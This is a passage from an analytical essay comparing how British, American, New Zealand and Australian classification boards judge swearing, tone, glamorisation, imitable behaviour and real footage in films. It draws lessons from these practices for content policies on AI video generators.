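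New Zealand offers better evidence of inconsistency, because the law requires its Classification Office to explain its decisions. Since 2005, the Office has been able to restrict a film by age for "highly offensive language" likely to cause serious harm to younger people. For *Offensive Language and Serious Harm*, Wilson (2017) read the Office's reports on 30 films, as well as on books and other items. The Office called the F-word "offensive in nature" in a documentary about the band Pearl Jam. In *The Message*, a spy thriller, it decided the same word was not highly offensive, partly because a person under torture can reasonably be expected to swear. The Office also described children getting used to such language as a serious harm in some reports and as a lesser one in others.

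Wilson examined only a selection of cases, and inconsistent reasons don't always produce inconsistent ratings. *The Message*, for example, has several torture scenes that might justify a restriction by themselves. But her study suggests that, because the rule left open whether context counts, some of the Office's staff judged the word alone and others judged it in its scene.

The Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026), which contains the full results of the survey that found high trust in the ratings, gives some support to counting how often a word is used. Parents read short descriptions of invented films and placed each one on a scale from 1 to 100, running from G to NC-17. The number of times a word appeared affected the rating. On average, parents would accept three uses of "bastard" in a PG film, while a single "shit" took a film to the border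 of PG-13. Genre made no difference to the predicted rating, whether the film was a comedy, a documentary or a superhero film.

However, genre gives only limited context. Nobody told the parents whether a character swore at a child or at a bush, and the BBFC relies on such differences. We can't tell from the exercise how the parents would have judged the therapy scenes.

The same survey weakens part of Graves's case. In 2010 she suggested that bad language especially bothered parents in the Midwest and the South, while parents on the coasts were more concerned with violence. In the new survey, concern about profane language varied only from 32 to 36 per cent across nine regions, and it was as high on the Pacific coast as anywhere. In every region, more parents worried about violence than about language. These averages depend on how the survey grouped its items, but they don't suggest that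 American parents want language treated more strictly than violence.

In practice, both countries consider context as well as how often a word occurs. The BBFC still takes frequency into account. CARA's rules, as revised in 2020, allow a PG-13 despite extra F-words if two-thirds of the raters, in a special vote, think most parents would accept that rating because of the context or because the words are inconspicuous. According to the Motion Picture Association's *Common Descriptor Elements*, a guide for parents that Deseret News (2025) called more specific than anything before it, a PG-13 film may contain one F-word and, "although not the norm, possibly one or two more". The context of racial slurs can also affect whether a film gets an R.

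The American mixture is the easier of the two to hand to software or a large team of reviewers, because it starts with a count that anyone can check and requires more than an ordinary majority to depart from it. Its weakness is that the count decides nearly every case, so the limit has to be well chosen. Only 43 per cent of the parents surveyed thought that a film containing the F-word could suit a PG-13, so even the single use that CARA permits is more than most of them would accept.

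### Why shorter works get stricter treatment

The BBFC applies the same guidelines to trailers as to films, but its *Rate a Trailer* explains that the board is somewhat more cautious with trailers, for two reasons. People don't choose the trailers shown before a film, so a family at a gentle comedy may have to sit through thirty seconds of a horror film. A trailer is also short and self-contained, so it has less story context to justify borderline material.

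This caution applies only to the trailer's own content, so an 18-rated film can have a 12A trailer if the distributor leaves out the strong material. In the United States, a separate body reviews film advertising under the Motion Picture Association's *Advertising Administration Rules* (2025) and tries to place trailers before compatible films. About a fifth of the parents in the 2026 survey had seen a trailer in the past year that seemed wrong for the film it preceded.

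Music videos also have little story. Under the BBFC's guidelines, a short, self-contained video is less likely to have a context that justifies strong material, and the Board pays attention to behaviour that parents don't want to see made attractive. A three-minute video may show a singer enjoying drugs and end before any of the consequences that a two-hour drama could show, such as hospital treatment or death.

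Only one of the two reasons for strictness with trailers applies to every viewing of a generated clip. A user who asks for a bloody sword fight has chosen to see one, but people scrolling past it in a public feed have not, like the family watching trailers. The clip lacks a story in both cases, which makes it harder to judge even when the only viewer is the person who asked for it.

Frequency also stops being useful for clips this short. The BBFC allows fewer F-words in a television episode than in a feature film, because it considers how often they occur relative to the running time. *23 Walks* has seven in 102 minutes, or about one every fifteen minutes. One F-word in a ten-second clip is the same rate as 612 in *23 Walks*, but nobody would rate the clip on that basis. For very short clips, policy writers have to decide whether to allow the word at all, and then look at how the character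 uses it.

Being strict with everything short penalises some serious work. A road-safety advert may need a horrifying crash to make its point, and it has perhaps half a minute to do so. If strong material must have a story around it, film-makers with two hours will always find that rule easier to satisfy than anyone with thirty seconds, however serious the shorter work's purpose.

### Educational videos and claimed purposes

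Educational videos are the main case where a short work can justify strong material without a story. When the BBFC rates a video for schools, including sex education, it considers the educational purpose and how pupils will watch it, for example in a classroom with a teacher to explain it. At 18, its guidelines have allowed explicit images of sexual activity in works that genuinely seek to inform people about sexuality or health. CARA makes a smaller allowance, under which a PG film may include a mother breastfeeding, classical art of the sort found in museums, or brief nudity in a documentary about a culture where nudity is normal.

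American parents may be stricter than CARA about nude art. In the Motion Picture Association's survey, a film with nothing objectionable in it scored an average of 33, near the top of PG. Adding a nude painting or sculpture raised the average to 39, which is PG-13. Because the film started so close to PG-13, the six-point rise is more informative than the change of category.

An educational video is justified partly by the setting in which it is shown. The teacher can choose the age group, stop the recording and answer questions. If somebody uploads the video unchanged to a public site, viewers no longer have a teacher to do these things.

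One objection is that if purpose can justify strong material, anybody can claim one. A pornographer can add a doctor and call the film educational, and a director can call a torture scene a study of cruelty. Much can depend on whether such a claim is accepted. The Arts Law Centre of Australia's *Submission to the Senate Inquiry* describes artistic merit as critical in deciding whether a work is rated R 18+ or banned.

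The boards judge the purpose apparent in the work, and the label on the box doesn't settle it. If a doctor speaks for one minute and the sex lasts fifty, an examiner can see what the video is for. Australia's law on terrorism uses a similar test. The Classification Board must refuse a film that advocates a terrorist act, but a film does not count as advocacy if its depiction "could reasonably be considered" merely part of public debate, entertainment or satire. The test is generous because a depiction only has to be reasonably open to an innocent reading, but the film-maker's word is not enough to pass it.

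Some rules also limit how far a work's purpose can excuse its content. Australia exempts natural history films, recordings of sporting events and several other kinds of documentary from classification, but a film loses the exemption if its content would probably earn an M or higher. New Zealand goes further and bans works that promote certain activities, such as torture, whatever the work's merit or purpose. The Classification Office still has to decide whether a work promotes the activity or only shows it.

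Requiring film-makers to show a serious purpose on screen guards against those who lie about having one, because it takes time and money and leaves evidence that an examiner can inspect. It does less to guard against the examiners' own taste. Woolley complained that the BBFC had recognised a serious purpose in a film about a king but missed it in a film about factory workers. CARA avoids this problem by refusing to judge quality or social value, but that also means it can't give *The King's Speech* credit for its purpose.

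Anyone using a video generator can claim a purpose with almost no effort, for example by typing "for a medical lecture" before asking for an open wound. The purpose may not be visible in the finished clip either, because eight seconds of a wound made for a surgeon can look the same as eight seconds made for a horror fan.

Another approach, used in Australian law, is to check who is making the claim. An approved cultural institution can show unclassified films without submitting each one. To qualify, it must have a sound reputation, meet training requirements and pay a fee. It must also keep unaccompanied under-15s out of films likely to be rated M or MA 15+, and everyone under 18 out of those likely to be rated R 18+. Even then, it may not show anything the Classification Board would probably refuse to classify. A generator company could give hospitals and film studios wider permissions on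 similar terms, though this wouldn't help a student or amateur film-maker who has an equally good reason but no institution to apply through.

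## Tone and glamorisation: showing something versus approving of it

A film can glamorise something its director meant to condemn. A director who wants to warn teenagers about cocaine may spend an hour on the parties and five minutes on the hospital, and some of the audience will remember the parties. Boards therefore judge tone, the overall feeling and attitude of a work, as well as its purpose. The BBFC gave theme and tone more weight in its 2014 guidelines, particularly at 12A and 15, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

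Tone includes both mood and approval, and boards worry about them for different reasons. A bleak film may upset a child without making anything in it look attractive, while a cheerful film about stealing cars may make theft look fun without upsetting anyone. Reducing one problem can make the other worse. Showing how much a beating hurts makes violence less appealing but the scene harder to watch. According to the BBFC's guide to violence, dwelling on a victim's pain may lead to a higher rating. A film that ignores the pain can therefore get a lower rating than one that takes it seriously, which fits the aim of preventing nightmares but not that of teaching children that violence hurts people.

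### From showing an act to inviting it

A film that shows a man driving home drunk depicts drunk driving, and so does a road-safety advert with the same scene. The film normalises drunk driving if everyone in the story does it and nobody remarks on it. It endorses drunk driving if the story presents the driver as right, perhaps by making a fool of the friend who tries to take his keys. It glamorises drunk driving if the car is beautiful, the drive is thrilling and the passenger is impressed. It invites viewers to take part if it urges them to drive drunk too, or encourages them to share the driver's pleasure in frightening other people.

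Glamorising something and approving of it don't always go together. Many gangster films make a criminal's life look glamorous but still treat the criminal as wrong, while a drab drama about a mercy killing can endorse the killing. A reviewer with a single box marked "promotes harmful behaviour" would have to treat both kinds of film alike.

The BBFC is strictest with works that invite the viewer to find harm appealing. Its guidelines allow it to refuse to classify even an adult work that makes rape look appealing or draws the viewer into complicity with the attacker. The early censors could object to a film merely for showing an act. From 1915, the Board kept drug-taking out of films altogether because, by the BBFC's account, it thought such scenes might arouse curiosity.

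### How examiners recognise approval

The BBFC's guide to drugs explains glamorisation mainly through examples, such as linking drugs with success, wealth or sex. A film can make that link briefly and still be rated 15 if other scenes undercut it. Without this "counterbalance", it will probably be rated 18.

For two films in the guide, the rating depended largely on whether the film showed drugs doing harm. In the drama *Beautiful Boy*, a teenage addict called Nic and a friend take drugs and then have sex. Presenting drugs as good for sex would normally point to an 18. The Board rated the film 15 because the rest of it shows Nic's health collapsing, other people overdosing, and health professionals giving repeated warnings. *Loro*, about the Italian politician Silvio Berlusconi, has a long pool party at which pills rain from the sky and stylish guests dance and have sex. The Board rated it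 18 because nobody seems to suffer for the drug use and no other scene clearly challenges it.

Whom the audience admires also matters. In *Whitney Houston: I Wanna Dance With Somebody*, the singer's drug use increases as she becomes more famous, so a young fan might connect the two. The BBFC still passed the film at 12A. The film keeps the harder drugs mostly out of sight, and addiction damages Houston's health, relationships and career before it leads to her death. In violent scenes, an examiner can ask whether the victim is a person whose suffering counts or only a target for the hero. The BBFC also looks for glamorised weapons, especially easily available ones such as knives.

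Music and humour are less reliable signs because both can have opposite effects in different scenes. A cheerful song usually makes a robbery more fun, but it may make a massacre more horrible. A joke can show that nobody is really hurt, as in slapstick, or it can invite the audience to laugh at someone who is, so an examiner has to work out what the joke is about. The BBFC's 2023 research found that people would accept some stronger sex references at 15, especially in comic contexts, but sexual violence remained their greatest concern.

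An unhappy ending is weak evidence by itself that a film disapproves of what it shows. Hollywood's old Production Code did not let criminals get away with their crimes, but a gangster could still enjoy fine clothes and fast cars for most of the film as long as he was punished at the end. The BBFC's test for drugs at 15 is whether the content as a whole promotes them, so an examiner has some reason to discount a death rushed into the last five minutes.

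### Cumulative impact and why cuts may not help

Cumulative impact is the combined effect of many moments, none of which would decide the rating alone. A film in which one character sneers at a homeless man may need no more than a PG. If every sympathetic character sneers at homeless people throughout, the film promotes contempt for them, even though no single scene would do so alone.

This limits what a distributor can achieve by cutting. An editor can remove a headbutt to get a 12A, but according to the BBFC's guidelines, optional cuts are unlikely to fix a tonal problem that runs throughout a work. In the invented example, the editor would have to take something out of nearly every scene. Cutting can also make the tone worse if it removes scenes that show the consequences, as the Board discovered with *Straw Dogs*.

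### *Straw Dogs*

In Sam Peckinpah's 1971 film *Straw Dogs*, an American academic and his English wife, Amy, move to a Cornish village, where two local men rape her. Amy's response to the first man is ambiguous, but she is clearly distressed by the second. According to the BBFC's *Straw Dogs (1971)*, the Board worried that viewers might think she had enjoyed the assault, particularly if they saw the scene out of context.

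The Board asked for small cuts before the film was finished, then gave it an X certificate for cinemas. Several councils banned it anyway. It remained legally available on video until March 1988, when it needed a separate certificate to stay on sale. James Ferman, then the Board's director, decided this was not the time to give it one. A man had recently shot many people in the town of Hungerford, and concern about violent videos was high. Video also let viewers replay the rape without the rest of the film, and Ferman's staff feared this would feed the fantasies of potential offenders.

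In 1997, a distributor submitted a version edited for the American market, with much of the second rape removed. The Board thought the edit made matters worse because it kept Amy's ambiguous response and removed much of what contradicted it. The Board asked for more than three minutes of further cuts, but by then the distributor had lost the rights. The Board refused this version in 1999 and also refused the uncut film, which another company had submitted.

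Three years later, the Board passed the uncut film at 18. Its guidelines now placed more emphasis on adults' right to choose, and this time it sought outside opinions. Clinical psychologists who worked with sex offenders said the film was not harmful. In their view, the second assault and Amy's later flashbacks undermined any suggestion that she had welcomed the rape. The Board also showed the film to 26 members of the public. Twenty would accept it uncut at 18, five wanted minor cuts, and one wanted it refused.

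Neither group could measure what the film would do to viewers. Twenty-six people is a small sample, and the psychologists were giving an informed opinion. But the psychologists knew much more about sex offenders than an ordinary examiner does, and the Board's fear in 1988 had been about offenders. They also judged tone, but across the whole film, and posting the first assault online as a short clip would bring back the problem that worried Ferman.

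### *Bob Marley: One Love*

The BBFC gave this 2024 film about Marley's life a 12A, although he and his friends smoke cannabis throughout. He is a hero, is successful and comes to no harm from the drug, so by the signs described so far, the film should count as glamorising cannabis. Rigby (2024), in *British Board of Film Classification updates its rating standards*, reports that it would previously have been a 15.

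The BBFC gives its reasons in the content advice on its *Bob Marley* page. Cannabis has religious significance for Rastafarians. The characters seldom mention the drug or its effects, and the film does not "draw undue attention" to it. Viewers are meant to admire Marley for his music, and nobody suggests that cannabis made it better. The film arguably normalises cannabis, but it does not glamorise it. The BBFC also uses the milder term "drug use" for this film, but "drug misuse" for the Whitney Houston film.

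The decision only partly fits the Board's published standard. In March 2024, the BBFC announced that people had become slightly more accepting of cannabis at 12A, provided that it was not "detailed, glamorised or frequent". Cannabis use is frequent in *One Love*. Rigby attributes the rating to these new guidelines, but the Board rated the film in January and the guidelines took effect in May. The Board had been consulting the public throughout 2023, so it may well have known the results already. Either way, the examiners appear to have given more weight to how the film shows the smoking than to how often.

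Australia's board was even less concerned about the drug use. Australian Classification's *Bob Marley* lists the film as M for violence and coarse language and describes the drug use as having "mild impact".

### *13 Reasons Why* and the evidence on suicide

Boards assume that how a film portrays an act can change what viewers do. The Netflix series *13 Reasons Why* has become the main test of that assumption for suicide. Released on 31 March 2017, it follows a teenage girl who dies by suicide and leaves recordings for the people she blames. Its makers believed that showing how terrible her death was would deter others.

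The New Zealand Classification Office's *13 Reasons Why* (2017) credits the series with "significant merit", including its treatment of sexual consent, but objects that it presents the girl's death as a logical and almost unavoidable result of what happened to her. It also objects that the series includes little about mental illness and that the adults in it offer little useful help. The Office created a new rating, RP18, which restricts the series to adults and those "accompanied by a parent or guardian", according to the legal wording quoted in the Equal Justice Project's *A New Category of Censorship* (2017). The Office considered setting the age at 16 but decided that this would leave out 16- and 17-year-olds, who were at greater risk.

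The idea was that a parent could supply the counterbalance the series lacked. However, the rating came nearly four weeks after the series was released, when many teenagers had already watched it. At the time, New Zealand law did not require streaming services to show local ratings, and the Classification Office's *New rules for streaming platforms* cites the series as a reason for changing that.

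Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, examined monthly American deaths from 2013 to 2017, allowing for seasonal patterns and a suicide rate that was already rising. Among people aged 10 to 17, the suicide rate in April 2017 was 28.9 per cent higher than predicted. Using a separate forecast, they estimated 195 additional deaths in this age group between April and December. They found no significant change in suicides among adults. Homicides, which they tracked to check whether something else had disrupted young people's lives, did not change significantly either.

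Two of their results fit the explanation poorly. They had expected girls to be more affected because the main character is a girl, but the increase was statistically significant only among boys. The rate was also higher than forecast in March, when the series had been available for no more than a day.

Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, used a different statistical model and found that the April rise among boys was no greater than the March rise, with no effect in later months. In his view, Bridge's team had mistaken a general increase for an effect of the series, since the suicide rate among young men aged 15 to 19 rose by 20 per cent between 2016 and 2017. Suicide among girls rose slightly in April only, possibly by chance.

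In *Romer study fails at following core principles of reanalysis*, Bridge and colleagues replied that they had accounted for the trend, that Romer had ignored the seasons, and that he had reproduced their April result for boys. They added that Netflix was already advertising the series in March and that a boy in it also attempts suicide. Romer answered that a trailer would then need to affect viewers about as much as the series, which few researchers would expect.

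Other studies have not settled the matter. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a systematic review, describes an Ontario study that found 40 more suicides than expected among people under 30, an increase of 18 per cent, and a later analysis by Romer that found no effect in the United States after he removed seasonal patterns and longer trends. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) combined the Ontario study with an American one and also found an 18 per cent increase. But two members of the review team had led those studies, and the team found signs that studies with no effect had gone unpublished.

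More young people than expected died in April 2017. The series is a plausible reason for some of those deaths, but the March figures make it hard to say how many. This evidence is enough to justify caution with a series aimed at teenagers, but it does not establish the figure of 195 deaths.

These studies are also weaker evidence about tone than about the series, because they compare the months before and after its release, not a fatalistic drama with a hopeful one. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found the most consistent increases after stories that focused on a death and offered little hope, although they had few good studies to compare. Romer describes a survey of second-season viewers in which some vulnerable viewers who watched to the end seemed better off, while those who stopped partway seemed worse off. The viewers chose when to stop, so distress may have made them stop rather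 than resulted from stopping. But if the result holds, an excerpt could be more harmful than the whole. Netflix later removed the scene of the girl's death.

### Smoking in films

Researchers have studied smoking in films for longer, and they have been able to follow individual children. *Impact of Smoking and Vaping in Films on Smoking and Vaping Uptake* (Hassanein, Barker and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 studies of 28,554 young people who had never smoked when the studies began. Those who saw the most smoking in films were 1.39 times as likely to start smoking as those who saw the least. In seven of the studies, the risk increased with the amount of smoking seen.

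Teenagers who watch a lot of adult films may also be more rebellious or have less watchful parents. Most of the studies tried to allow for such differences, but the effect of smoking in films is also hard to separate from that of their other content. Farrelly, Kamyab and colleagues (2012), in *Movie Smoking and Youth Initiation*, followed teenagers in New York State and measured how much smoking they had seen in films, and how much sex, violence and swearing. The two measures had a correlation of 0.995, which made it impossible to tell their effects apart. The smoking measure also predicted which teenagers would hit, slap or shove people, which seeing smoking on screen is unlikely to cause.

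Experiments avoid this problem because researchers control what people see. Farrelly and colleagues describe one in which participants who saw film clips with smoking were more likely to smoke during a break than those who saw the same clips with the cigarettes digitally removed. In another, young people with no previous inclination to smoke were at greater risk of smoking after seeing characters smoke to be sociable. Among those already at risk, the scenes that had this effect were the ones that showed smoking as relaxing. This is direct evidence that the way films portray smoking affects viewers, though it covers only the short term.

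In 2007, the Motion Picture Association announced that CARA, the American rating body, would consider adult smoking as one factor in a rating, taking into account whether it was pervasive, whether the film glamorised it, and whether a historical setting explained it. Campaigners had wanted an R for almost any film with smoking. In 2010, according to a survey that Farrelly and colleagues cite, 31 per cent of the top-grossing films rated G, PG or PG-13 still contained tobacco. The BBFC similarly reserves higher ratings for smoking or vaping that looks promotional or glamorous, especially if the film might appeal to children.

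The long-term studies give little support to that choice. Most of them counted how often characters smoked in the films each child had seen, giving glamorous and unglamorous smoking equal weight. If the link they found is causal, it is a reason to reduce smoking in children's films, whether or not the smoking looks glamorous.

It is also unclear whether a warning can counterbalance what a film shows. India requires films with smoking to carry anti-tobacco messages. *Prospective study of exposure to smoking imagery in films* followed 33,676 Indian pupils for a year and found no significant link between seeing films that followed these rules and becoming more open to smoking. The messages may still have had an effect too small for the study to detect, but a company shouldn't assume that a caption will cancel out the effect of a clip.

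### Whether tone is too subjective to regulate

Two sensible people can watch the same film and disagree about whether it approves of its hero. The Board itself reached opposite conclusions about *Straw Dogs* within three years, and it also reversed its position on the horror film *The Last House on the Left*. According to the BBFC's *New Guidelines 2000*, the Board refused the film for cinemas in 1974 and again in 2000, and in 2001 it demanded cuts to scenes in the video version that eroticised sexual violence. The distributor appealed, and the Video Appeals Committee sided with the Board, but in 2008 the Board passed the film uncut.

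Satire is harder still, because a satirist often has to make something look attractive before showing what is wrong with it. In *Loro*, a film about corruption and deceit, the ridiculous shower of pills may well be meant to mock the guests. The Board gave the film an 18 because no other scene clearly challenged the party. A viewer who already despises Berlusconi's circle doesn't need such a scene, but a 15-year-old who has barely heard of him might. Requiring a counterbalance also favours films that spell out their message. In *Beautiful Boy*, doctors warn people about drugs, while a subtler film might leave viewers to notice that nobody at the party looks happy.

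The BBFC can reply that ignoring tone would be worse, because a rule that counted only drug-taking would treat *Beautiful Boy* and an advert for drugs alike. The Board also tested its judgement of the Whitney Houston film and *Beautiful Boy* on members of the public, who supported the ratings of 12A and 15 respectively. Examiners can usually support a judgement about tone by pointing to something on screen, such as an overdose or a victim whom nobody helps. None of this shows that different examiners would reach the same rating, but a board can measure that.

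This defence, like the Board's case for acting without proof of harm, works better for age ratings than for bans. The people who misread *Straw Dogs* kept it out of British video shops for 14 years. A company that blocks clips for their tone should expect to make the same mistake more often, because a ten-second parody of a cigarette advert may include nothing that distinguishes it from a real one.

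## Realism, copyable detail and real footage

The word "realistic" covers at least four properties, and a shot can have any one of them without the others. A blurred security-camera recording of a murder shows a real event but may look less convincing than the dragon in an expensive fantasy film. Someone could reasonably call either one realistic.

| Property | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
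| Lifelike appearance | A computer-generated dragon with convincing skin and weight | It frightens or sickens viewers more |
| Credible everyday situation | A crude cartoon of a father hitting his son at dinner | Viewers recognise their own lives in it |
| Accurate technique | A line drawing that correctly shows how to defeat a lock | Somebody copies it |
| Record of a real event | A blurred recording of a killing | Somebody was hurt, and their family may see it |

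The BBFC's 2024 guidelines tend to lower the rating for staged or fantasy violence and raise it for believable gang violence or domestic abuse. The rating may rise further if a film shows a criminal technique that is new to most of its audience. A big-budget battle between orcs can therefore get a lower rating than a low-budget drama in which a man beats his wife in their kitchen.

If a company's policy restricts "realistic violence" without saying whether it means a realistic appearance or a realistic situation, its reviewers will have to guess. Reviewers who judge by appearance will block the dragon and allow the cartoon father, and those who judge by situation will do the reverse.

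### What makes behaviour copyable

Imitable behaviour is a dangerous act shown in a way that viewers might copy. The BBFC considers how easy the act is to copy, how likely the audience is to try it, whether the risks are obvious, and whether the film gives viewers information they didn't already have.

A children's comedy that showed a boy hiding in a tumble dryer during hide-and-seek would be worrying because any child with a dryer at home could copy him, a five-year-old might well want to, and the machine doesn't look dangerous. A film about a man wrestling a crocodile is far more violent but raises almost none of these worries. New information matters more in films about crime. A careful close-up of a burglar getting past an alarm might teach viewers something they didn't know, unlike a shot of one breaking a window.

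How lifelike a clip looks hardly affects any of this, because a cartoon can show the dryer just as clearly and may reach younger children. Accuracy matters but is hard to judge. A reviewer who doesn't know how to get past an alarm can't tell whether a clip has the method right. A company could instead judge how much step-by-step detail the clip gives, which any reviewer can see. It would then block some clips with detailed instructions that don't work.

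For about twenty years, the BBFC applied a much simpler rule to martial-arts weapons. According to the BBFC's *Enter The Dragon (1973)*, the Board gave Bruce Lee's film an X certificate with five cuts, partly because its Secretary, Stephen Murphy, thought audiences could easily imitate some of the fighting. But when a cinema exhibitor from Bridgend warned that one scene could inspire attacks on the police, Murphy replied that he could "find no evidence" for this.

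Later in the decade, the press covered the spread of chainsticks, two short sticks joined by a chain, among young Londoners. In December 1979 Murphy's successor, James Ferman, recalled the film and asked the distributor to remove the chainsticks from the film, its trailer and its posters. The Board was soon routinely removing chainsticks, throwing stars and flails from kung-fu videos.

Ferman had better grounds to suspect imitation than the Board often has, because chainsticks were an unusual weapon in Britain and spread while films featuring them were popular. But the press coverage couldn't establish how many people got the idea from a film, and nobody seems to have checked whether the cuts reduced that number.

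The rule also covered an object regardless of how a film used it, as the BBFC's handling of *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles II* shows. In the 1991 children's comedy, a turtle swings a string of sausages. An examiner thought most of the violence was mild enough for a U, but a report recorded "real confusion between chainsticks and sausages". The distributor told the Board that they were sausages. Ferman thought they would still look like chainsticks "to any streetwise 8 year old", so the Board told the distributor to keep the swinging to a minimum.

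Ferman had a point, since a turtle can demonstrate the movement with sausages as well as with sticks. However, a child who copied the turtle exactly would also have used sausages, which are unlikely to hurt anyone.

Public concern about chainsticks declined during the 1990s, while concern about knives grew. The Board still kept the chainstick cuts to *Enter the Dragon* in 1993 and 1996. It dropped the ban in 1999 and began to ask instead whether a film glamorised its weapons. It passed *Enter the Dragon* uncut at 18 in 2001 and lowered the rating to 15 in 2023. In 2002 it allowed the Ninja Turtles sausage scene to be restored, at PG.

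If an AI video company keeps a list of forbidden objects, its classifier will block harmless things that resemble them, and the list may well outlast the fashion that prompted it.

### Knives in *The Dark Knight*

In 2008 the BBFC gave a 12A to *The Dark Knight*, a Batman film in which the villain, the Joker, threatens people with a knife. At the time, the press was heavily covering the deaths of teenagers in knife attacks. According to the BBFC's case study *The Dark Knight*, the Board received 364 complaints about the film, 42 per cent of all its complaints that year. In a typical year, it received about 450 complaints in total.

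Some people complained that the knife scenes were insensitive and could encourage copycat attacks. People also objected to the bleak tone, the heroine's death and one character's burned face.

The Board's guidelines said that "easily accessible weapons should not be glamorised", and the Board argued that this film didn't glamorise them. The Joker is a deranged villain, and the film doesn't dwell on his knife or make it look attractive. The Board contrasted him with Lara Croft, the heroine of *Tomb Raider*, whom young viewers are much more likely to want to be. That film had to show her knives less often to get a 12 in 2001.

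This answers the worry about copying well, but it answers the worry about distress less well. Viewers don't have to admire the Joker to be frightened when he presses a knife to a woman's face. Batman makes the film a fantasy, but the knife and the bank are still familiar. The BBFC's content advice for the home release refers to "strong fantasy violence" but adds that the violence often occurs in realistic settings, such as a bank robbery.

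The complaints are poor evidence of public opinion. Fewer than one in ten of the people who called the film unsuitable for children had taken any children to see it, and most complaints arrived in the week that the *Daily Mail* campaigned against the rating. When the Board later consulted the public, 69 per cent of respondents who had seen the film supported the 12A, while 30 per cent thought it too low. The consultation also found that a fantasy setting did not always offset violence or threat, and the Board's 2009 guidelines dealt directly with tone.

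In one scene, the Joker slams a man's head onto a table where a pencil is standing upright, and the pencil disappears. Some complainants told the Board that they had seen it enter the man's eye, but the film shows no impact, blood or wound. An output check that looks for injuries in individual frames wouldn't find one here. A rule about lifelike gore is easy to write into a policy, but it would miss this scene too.

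The Board still relies on the distinction between accessible and fantastic weapons. Screen Daily reports that 13 people complained about the violence in *Dune: Part Two*, including its knives, after the Board rated it 12A. The Board replied that the film has a science-fiction setting and "fantastical weaponry" instead of real-world weapons that children might have access to. This is less persuasive than its defence of *The Dark Knight*. Despite the science-fiction setting, the hero of *Dune* fights with a blade, and a child who admires him can find one in the kitchen.

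### When the injury is real

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed nearly 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook. The country's Chief Censor called in the video two days later, and the Classification Office banned it the next day.

New Zealand's Classification Office couldn't ban the gunman's video under the law's strictest provision just for showing murder. The country's Court of Appeal had held that depicting an act doesn't in itself promote it, and that something in the treatment must do so. The Office's *Notice of Decision Under Section 38(1)* (2019) identified several such features. Nothing in the video condemned the killing, and the gunman offered advice to anyone who might want to imitate him. His helmet camera also made viewers see the victims from his point of view, and the Office wrote that he "quite literally brings the viewer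 with him".

A member of the public asked for a review, arguing among other things that the video might show a drill or a mock-up, in which case it was not really violent. The Office answered that it was plainly a record of the attack. The Film and Literature Board of Review (2019) decided that it did not need to settle the point. Its members considered the video on its face, setting aside what they knew from the news, so by the same reasoning they would have banned a convincing fake too. They unanimously found that the video promoted extreme violence and cruelty, citing the music the gunman played, his laughter, and his description of the people he had shot as "targets".

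It still matters whether the footage is real. The Classification Office listed six kinds of harm that the video was likely to cause, and about half of them depend on a real attack. Relatives could see people they loved being killed, because the victims' faces and clothing are recognisable. Strangers would watch the worst moments of survivors' lives, and the killer would gain notoriety. A convincing fake could cause the other harms, which were shocking viewers, encouraging extremists and guiding future attackers. The police may also keep the video as evidence, which would make little sense if it didn't record a real attack.

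Two later decisions involved material that was less clearly real. In October 2019, TVNZ reported a ban on a video game in which the player is a killer named after the alleged gunman. Deaths in a video game aren't real, but the Chief Censor found that this one promoted killing and terrorism. The Classification Office's *Video featuring footage from March 15 Mosque attacks permanently banned* (2022) concerns a film that reused much of the livestream while a voice-over claimed the attacks were fabricated. The Office objected to the extreme violence and to how the film degraded the victims, and the second objection applies whether or not the film influences viewers.

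YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* also give weight to who filmed an event. The site may age-restrict footage of people hurt in a road accident, instead of removing it, if a news report explains what happened. But it may refuse footage that an attacker filmed during a deadly attack, even if the video has an educational or documentary purpose. Educational videos must include the explanation in the pictures or sound, not just in the description.

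A rule against real footage doesn't cover a clip generated entirely from text, because the clip doesn't record a real event. But some generators also accept video, so a user could upload part of a recording of an attack and have the software alter it. A user could also ask for a re-creation of a known attack, which might distress the victims' families almost as much as a recording would. YouTube already removes realistic simulations of dead people describing their own deaths, even though these videos aren't real footage.

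### When looking real is enough

Under British law, prosecutors do not need to prove that a sexual photograph of a child is genuine. Since 1995, the *Protection of Children Act 1978* has covered "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, whether made with computer graphics or by any other means. The law treats such an image as showing a child if that is the main impression it gives, even if some of the person's features are those of an adult.

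*The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making* explains that police and child-safety campaigners worried that digital technology would fall outside the original Act. For years the new term applied mainly to edited photographs, because entirely computer-made images still looked like drawings or renderings. Images made with recent AI probably meet the definition.

The law is meant to protect children from abuse in the making of images, and to stop images circulating in case they encourage abuse. The second aim applies whether or not anyone used a camera. Relying on appearance also helps prosecutors. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children* warns that people can alter a real photograph to look AI-generated. If prosecutors had to prove that every image was genuine, an abuser could disguise a photograph and claim it was synthetic.

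Under the guidance, prosecutors ask whether the image would look like a photograph if printed. The College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* describes a case in which AI images failed this test because they looked like cartoons. Failing the test doesn't make an image legal, because a separate offence dating from 2009 covers cartoons, illustrations and animations, as the Internet Watch Foundation points out. Appearance therefore helps determine which offence applies, and a company can't solve the problem by making its output less lifelike.

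The 1978 Act also covers images derived from photographs, such as tracings, even if they no longer look like photographs. A generator that turns an uploaded photograph into a cartoon could therefore produce an image that falls under the Act.

A similar rule on appearance applies to certain extreme sexual images of adults. In England and Wales, for example, the law can cover an explicit and realistic image of rape if a reasonable person would think the people in it were real, even without proof that they were.

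Appearance works as a test in these laws because they target narrow categories of sexual material. A realistic appearance would be a bad reason to ban violence in general. War films are full of wounds that look real, and boards routinely pass these films because audiences know the actors weren't hurt.

### YouTube's rule on lifelike game characters

YouTube has used age limits instead of bans for lifelike violence that is obviously fictional. In May 2025, according to its record of policy changes, it began age-restricting scripted videos with human actors that focus on torture or on a bloody, violent death. On 17 November it extended its age limits to some video game footage.

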